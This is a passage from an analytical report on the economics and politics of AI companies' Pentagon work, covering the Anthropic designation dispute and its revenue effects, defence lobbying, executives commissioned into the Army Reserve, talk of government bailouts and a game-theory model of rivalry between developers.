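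| What Anthropic might lose | Amount | Share of its revenue in the year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paused deal | $15 million | 0.04% |
| Pentagon agreement, a year's share of the ceiling | $100 million | 0.3% |
| Deals held up | $80 million | 0.2% |
| Feared loss of 2026 revenue, taking "billions" as $2 billion | $2 billion | 6% |

Anthropic made these claims in a lawsuit, where it had an incentive to make the harm look large. The estimate of billions assumed that the full ban would stay in force, which it did not. The claims about specific deals are easier to believe, though a customer that pauses a deal may still sign it later.

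If the $2 billion estimate is right, the government threatened about 20 times as much revenue as it could have paid Anthropic in a year under the agreement. Dubach estimated that all of Anthropic's government sales made up 2 percent of its revenue in early 2026, which would have been about $94 million in the first quarter. The threatened revenue would still be more than five times a year of government sales at that rate.

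The judges described the harm to Anthropic differently. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and giving more weight to the needs of a military at war. Lin wrote that the government's actions threatened to cripple Anthropic. But the D.C. Circuit was considering only the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude, while Lin was also considering Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, so their descriptions conflict less than they seem to.

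### Revenue before and after

Anthropic's revenue rose much faster after the break than its court filings would lead one to expect. OpenAI's growth is shown for comparison because OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's business.

| Quarter | Government action | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's growth from the previous quarter | OpenAI's growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | Talks over the limits | About $2.0 billion | – | – |
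| First of 2026 | Ban from February 27, partly suspended on March 26 | $4.7 billion | More than 100% | – |
| Second of 2026 | Pentagon exclusion in force | $11.6 billion | 144% | 18% |
| Third of 2026 | Pentagon exclusion in force | $17.0 billion | 47% | Almost 50% |

Losing the Pentagon's direct business did no visible damage to Anthropic's sales, as one would expect if that business was worth at most $100 million a year. Keeping the Pentagon's business did not visibly raise OpenAI's sales either. Even if the Pentagon spent up to its ceiling, spread evenly over two years, that spending would equal about a quarter of 1 percent of OpenAI's current revenue.

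Anthropic's growth could be masking losses as large as the ones it feared, so the table does not show that the dispute was harmless. Suppose the dispute cost Anthropic $1 billion of commercial sales in the second quarter. Without it, revenue would have been $12.6 billion instead of $11.6 billion, and growth would have been about 165 percent instead of 144 percent. Nobody could have detected that loss from the accounts.

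Demand for AI coding tools was booming in the same months and probably explains much more of the growth than anything the government did. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it could sell other customers the capacity that a lost customer would have used, and losing the contract hurt less than it would have in a slump.

The government's harshest measure, Hegseth's ban on business with contractors, also lasted only four weeks. Lin suspended it before most companies would have had time to rewrite their systems. What happened afterwards therefore shows much more about the effect of losing Pentagon work than about the effect of the wider ban, which could have cost Anthropic the most.

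OpenAI is also a poor comparison for Anthropic, because it had a much larger consumer business. A fair comparison would be a developer that sold the same coding tools to the same kinds of customers and accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's slow second quarter and fast third quarter probably have more to do with its price cuts and new advertising than with the military.

### Protesters and subscribers

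OpenAI's deal angered some ChatGPT users. On March 6 protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the Capitol in Washington. Some customers may have moved to Claude because Anthropic had refused. The publicity alone could also have helped Claude, which most consumers knew less well than ChatGPT.

Consumer sympathy could have contributed only a limited amount to Anthropic's revenue. Subscriptions, which include what consumers pay for Claude, supplied 21 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $7.0 billion, according to its accounts. Even on the unrealistic assumption that every subscriber joined in protest against OpenAI, usage fees would still have brought in about $26.2 billion, more than five times Anthropic's entire revenue in 2025. Consumer sympathy might still have been worth more than the Pentagon agreement, since nine months' share of the agreement's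 ceiling is $75 million, or about 1.1 percent of that subscription revenue.

OpenAI's revenue still grew by 18 percent in the quarter after its deal, though a boycott may have slowed its growth for a while.

### The political risk that remains

Anthropic warned investors about the dispute in the prospectus it filed on October 26, a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares in November. They presumably thought that the courts would keep the government away from Anthropic's commercial customers, or that the company was growing fast enough for the risk not to matter much.

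The government could add to that risk in several ways. The Pentagon could also win in the appeals courts on the 2010 law, although the government's appeal against Lin's first order has been waiting for the D.C. Circuit. In his post, Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon could exclude any developer that builds limits into its models and refuses to remove them.

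The dispute makes the revenue look even less attractive to a developer considering military work than the budget figures do. An agreement worth at most $100 million a year exposed Anthropic to a fight over terms that it had not faced when it signed. But staying out of defence would not remove the danger altogether, because contractors can build a commercial model into systems they sell to the military, and the 2018 law lets the Pentagon exclude the model even if its developer has never signed a Pentagon contract.

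## If the money is small, why do AI firms want the work?

The Pentagon agreement OpenAI signed in June 2025 was worth at most $200 million, which would cover the company's operating losses at the third-quarter 2026 rate for less than two days. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military*, written when the agreement was signed, argued that consumer revenue could not pay for training and running large models, so military work might be "essential for survival." The agreement is too small for that, so either the companies expect far more military money later or they want something other than money.

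### Conviction and what it costs

Defence technology executives say that democracies must stay ahead of China in military AI. Shyam Sankar of Palantir has said that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" because of regulation and bureaucracy, Toh and Ayoub report. Trae Stephens of Anduril has similarly argued that investing in defence technology helps to prevent unnecessary wars. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika used milder language, writing that democracies should lead the development of AI.

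A company selling software would say much the same things whether or not its executives believed them. Better evidence comes from cases where a company lost money by acting on its executives' convictions.

Palantir's founders could have found easier customers if they had only wanted growth. The company started in 2003, when most of Silicon Valley avoided government work, and first made a profit in 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

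Anthropic is another. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than its Pentagon agreement could have paid. The decision also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude's answers. Still, a company seeking only revenue would have kept the Chinese customers and accepted the Pentagon's terms, which Anthropic refused.

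Conviction is a weaker explanation for Google. Its leaders may believe what they wrote, but there is no public evidence that they have given up income for those beliefs, and military work is too small a part of Alphabet's business to show whether they would.

### What the lobbying money is for

Some companies may care less about the contracts than about government decisions on AI regulation, chip exports, and permits and electricity for data centres. Military work could make officials more willing to listen to them on these issues.

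The Bulletin examined nine AI firms that had recent Pentagon awards or owned large stakes in companies that did. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the firms and their employees also increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent. Some of that increase may only reflect hiring, since more employees means more donors.

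The Bulletin calls these sums modest beside what the five primes spend, "millions, not hundreds of millions". The larger figure must cover several years or include spending other than lobbying, because Lockheed Martin and RTX together spent $22.3 million on lobbying in 2025. The newer companies spend far more on lobbying relative to their sales. The table uses Toh and Ayoub's figures for lobbying and for Pentagon business, and the Pentagon figures are mostly obligations.

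| Company | Lobbying, 2025 | Pentagon business, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying per $1 million of Pentagon business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | $76 billion | about $150 |
| RTX | $10.6 million | $35 billion | about $300 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | $912 million | about $1,900 |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | $903 million | about $4,900 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since Palantir also lobbies for its other business and even a small contractor needs a few lobbyists. But Palantir's lobbying has doubled since 2020 and Anduril's has tripled, while Lockheed Martin's and RTX's has fallen slightly.

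Many of the newer companies' requests would make it easier to sell to the military. In 2023 Sankar told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should make more use of other transaction agreements, and a software industry coalition wrote to the Armed Services Committee arguing the same. This looks like an ordinary search for sales. The Bulletin's total also covers only defence lobbying, so it is poor evidence that firms use military work to influence anything else.

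To show that defence work wins companies favours outside defence, one would need an example of a company that received such a favour because of its defence work. The second Trump administration has done things that the AI industry wanted, but they also help companies with no military business. It repealed an order that made AI companies disclose safety tests, tried to stop states from regulating AI and relaxed export controls on advanced chips. Relaxing the export controls may also hurt American AI developers by strengthening their Chinese competitors.

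The same is true of permits and power. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in November 2025 that the government was focused on easing both, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a bill now before Congress is full of giveaways to the AI sector. If they are right, Meta will benefit as much as a company with classified contracts.

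The cryptocurrency industry gained influence without selling anything to the military. Toh and Ayoub describe how its political fund, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who wanted stricter rules, and how the industry then pushed for changes in federal law. AI investors and companies set up a similar fund, Leading the Future, in August 2025. Campaign spending is a more direct way to change AI rules than a Pentagon contract that loses money.

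### Four executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Sankar, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, who had previously worked at OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on AI and helps it recruit specialists. The officers skipped basic training, can often work remotely and serve about 120 hours a year, according to Quartz.

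The Army says the four will not take part in its contracts with private companies, and Quartz reports that they will not work on projects involving their own employers. Toh and Ayoub worry that advice from the four could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' technology. For example, Weil could, without breaking a rule, advise the Army to rely on commercial models instead of building its own, which would give OpenAI a better chance of selling it one.

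But Google and xAI would too, which makes the commissions a weak way for one company to get ahead of another. The commissions also belong to individuals. The Bulletin reports that Weil has since moved to Meta, so whatever access he has did not stay with OpenAI. The arrangement would look more like a search for sales if the Army bought noticeably more from the officers' employers than from similar companies after June 2025, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

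### Would the government rescue an AI company?

AI developers have committed to years of spending on computing, and a company that the military depends on might expect government help if its lenders lost patience. Congress has helped a major defence contractor in this way before. In 1971 it guaranteed up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed after the cost of its civilian airliner, the TriStar, nearly bankrupted the company. The Senate approved the guarantee by a single vote.

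In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop", or promise to cover losses, for the financing of AI infrastructure. She withdrew the word the same day, according to The National (2025). The next day Sam Altman wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that "otherwise lose in the market", as Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports.

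OpenAI did want some public help. Republic World's *OpenAI Seeks Government Loan Guarantees for Chip Plants, Not Data Centers* (2025) reports Altman's statement that the company had discussed federal loan guarantees for American chip factories, though not for data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) reports that OpenAI had also proposed making data centres eligible for manufacturing incentives. Altman said such measures were for the whole sector, but The Decoder (2025) pointed out that sector-wide loans would also shift risk to the public and that OpenAI would probably gain most.

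Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. The country had at least five leading developers, he wrote, and "If one fails, others will take its place." By that reasoning, military work would serve as insurance for a company only if it made the company hard to replace. A chatbot contract shared by four developers does not do that, and being first on classified networks did not protect Anthropic.

Later, in June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the idea with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders. On October 1, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported an interview in which Trump was asked again about those two companies and said, "I might."

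Trump's list doesn't fit the insurance theory well, because he wanted a share of Anthropic even while the Pentagon was excluding it from military work. OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a stake by July, while Anthropic and the White House had not discussed one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A company that wants the government to have an interest in its survival can offer it shares directly. But a stake is not a promise of rescue, and Trump described it as a way for Americans to share in the gains.

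The largest backstop discussed so far would come from a company rather than a government. In July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, was in talks to guarantee $250 billion of debt for an OpenAI data-centre campus in Ohio (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). That guarantee would be 1,250 times the ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement.

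If insurance were the main motive, the companies with the weakest finances would be the most eager for military work. OpenAI fits this pattern, since it loses money and moved quickly to take Anthropic's place, but Google signed a classified agreement even though it can borrow tens of billions of dollars in a quarter.

### Joining because a rival might

A company may also take military work because it fears what will happen if only its competitor does. Suppose two invented developers, Larkspur and Thistle, are each other's only rivals, and each must decide whether to sell to the military. The work brings in $30 million a year in revenue, which they split if both sell. Security, cleared staff and higher pay for unhappy engineers cost each seller $20 million.

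A company that stays out while its rival sells loses $15 million, because officials come to rely on the rival and ask its advice on new rules. If both stay out, neither gains nor loses.

| Yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars (invented) | Thistle stays out | Thistle sells |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur stays out | Larkspur 0, Thistle 0 | Larkspur −15, Thistle +10 |
| Larkspur sells | Larkspur +10, Thistle −15 | Larkspur −5, Thistle −5 |

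If Thistle stays out, Larkspur does better by selling, because it gains $10 million instead of nothing. If Thistle sells, Larkspur still does better by selling, because it loses $5 million instead of $15 million. Thistle reasons the same way, so both sell and both lose money, although both would have been better off if neither had sold. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the penalty for staying out alone. If it were $3 million instead of $15 million, Larkspur would prefer to stay out once Thistle was selling, and only one firm would do the work. The government can raise the penalty, as it showed when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

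A search for growth and rivalry would leave different evidence. A company looking for growth should turn to the military when its own sales slow, whereas a company worried about rivals should move soon after they do, even if its sales are booming. Three changes of policy opened the way for the present contracts:

- In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage rules. It still forbade people to use its models to develop weapons.
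- In November 2024 Meta let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, its family of AI models, despite a general ban on military uses in its terms.
- In February 2025 Google removed the pledge against weapons work that it had made after the Project Maven protests.

None of the three companies was short of growth at the time. Alphabet's and Meta's revenues both rose by more than 10 percent in 2024, and OpenAI's rose much faster. Meta's decision is especially hard to explain as a search for sales, because anyone can download Llama for free. Meta may have hoped to sell something else later, and in May 2025 it announced a partnership with Anduril on headsets for soldiers.

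OpenAI changed its policy ten months before Trump's election and Meta the day before it, but Quartz describes the industry as having changed its policies since the election. The election result cannot have caused either change, though Meta may have been preparing for it.

The three changes in 13 months could be companies following one another, or they could equally be separate responses to the same events, such as China's progress in AI and the war in Ukraine. The government price war of August 2025 is clearer evidence of rivalry. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, Anthropic matched the price within a week, and Google then offered its Gemini models for 47 cents. At those prices, the companies can't have been after the immediate revenue. They may have hoped to charge more once agencies depended on them, but how quickly they copied each other suggests that none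 wanted to be left out.

After the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed an open letter, the Bulletin reports. They asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Google and OpenAI made their classified deals anyway, as did Nvidia, SpaceX and others. OpenAI says its technology will not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

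An agreement to refuse defence work would be hard to keep even if the leading AI firms wanted one. When Google left Project Maven, other companies carried on with the work. If two developers made a pact, the Pentagon could still ask several others, and competitors who jointly refuse a customer may also break antitrust law.

Rivalry is probably the best explanation for why Google and OpenAI want defence work. It explains why companies would take work worth very little to them, even if their sales aren't slumping and they don't believe the work is good. It explains Palantir and Anduril poorly, because they started defence work before the large companies did.

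### Are the companies and the military merging?

Critics think that asking why each company wants the work misses a larger change. González, in *Militarising Big Tech*, describes the industry and the military as "increasingly fused" by finance, joint projects, research and infrastructure. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026), written with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of military contracts, and adds that companies have abandoned their own ethical limits. Toh and Ayoub stress the companies' part in making policy, pointing out that executives present AI as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as best able to supply it.

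Armies have always bought civilian products, including trucks, radios and office software, and American law requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before it develops its own. The usual reply is therefore that a general who uses Gemini is no more tied to Google than one who drives a Ford is to Ford. But an AI developer, unlike most truck makers, advises the military on its rules for using the product and keeps updating the product after the sale.

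A company whose interests have merged with the military's should suffer when the defence budget falls. Palantir and Anduril would, but Alphabet would hardly be affected. Privacy International and PAX examined the biggest companies, and their conclusion that the two sectors are fusing fits the smaller of those better than the larger.

The growth story fits investors best. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to the Bulletin, which is more than eight times the $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked in a year for the nine AI firms. Investors who paid that much need military spending on technology to rise a lot, and some now have a say in it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in defence companies, sits on a board that advises the Pentagon. Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary,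 came from Anduril, though he has said he will give up his remaining stock and stay out of most decisions that affect the company.

The president's family also has a financial interest. Reflection AI, a young developer that joined the classified-network agreements in the spring, has funding from 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. González told the Bulletin that many defence start-ups would fail but that the money available could keep growing "as long as we can be convinced, as taxpayers," to keep raising the Pentagon's budget.
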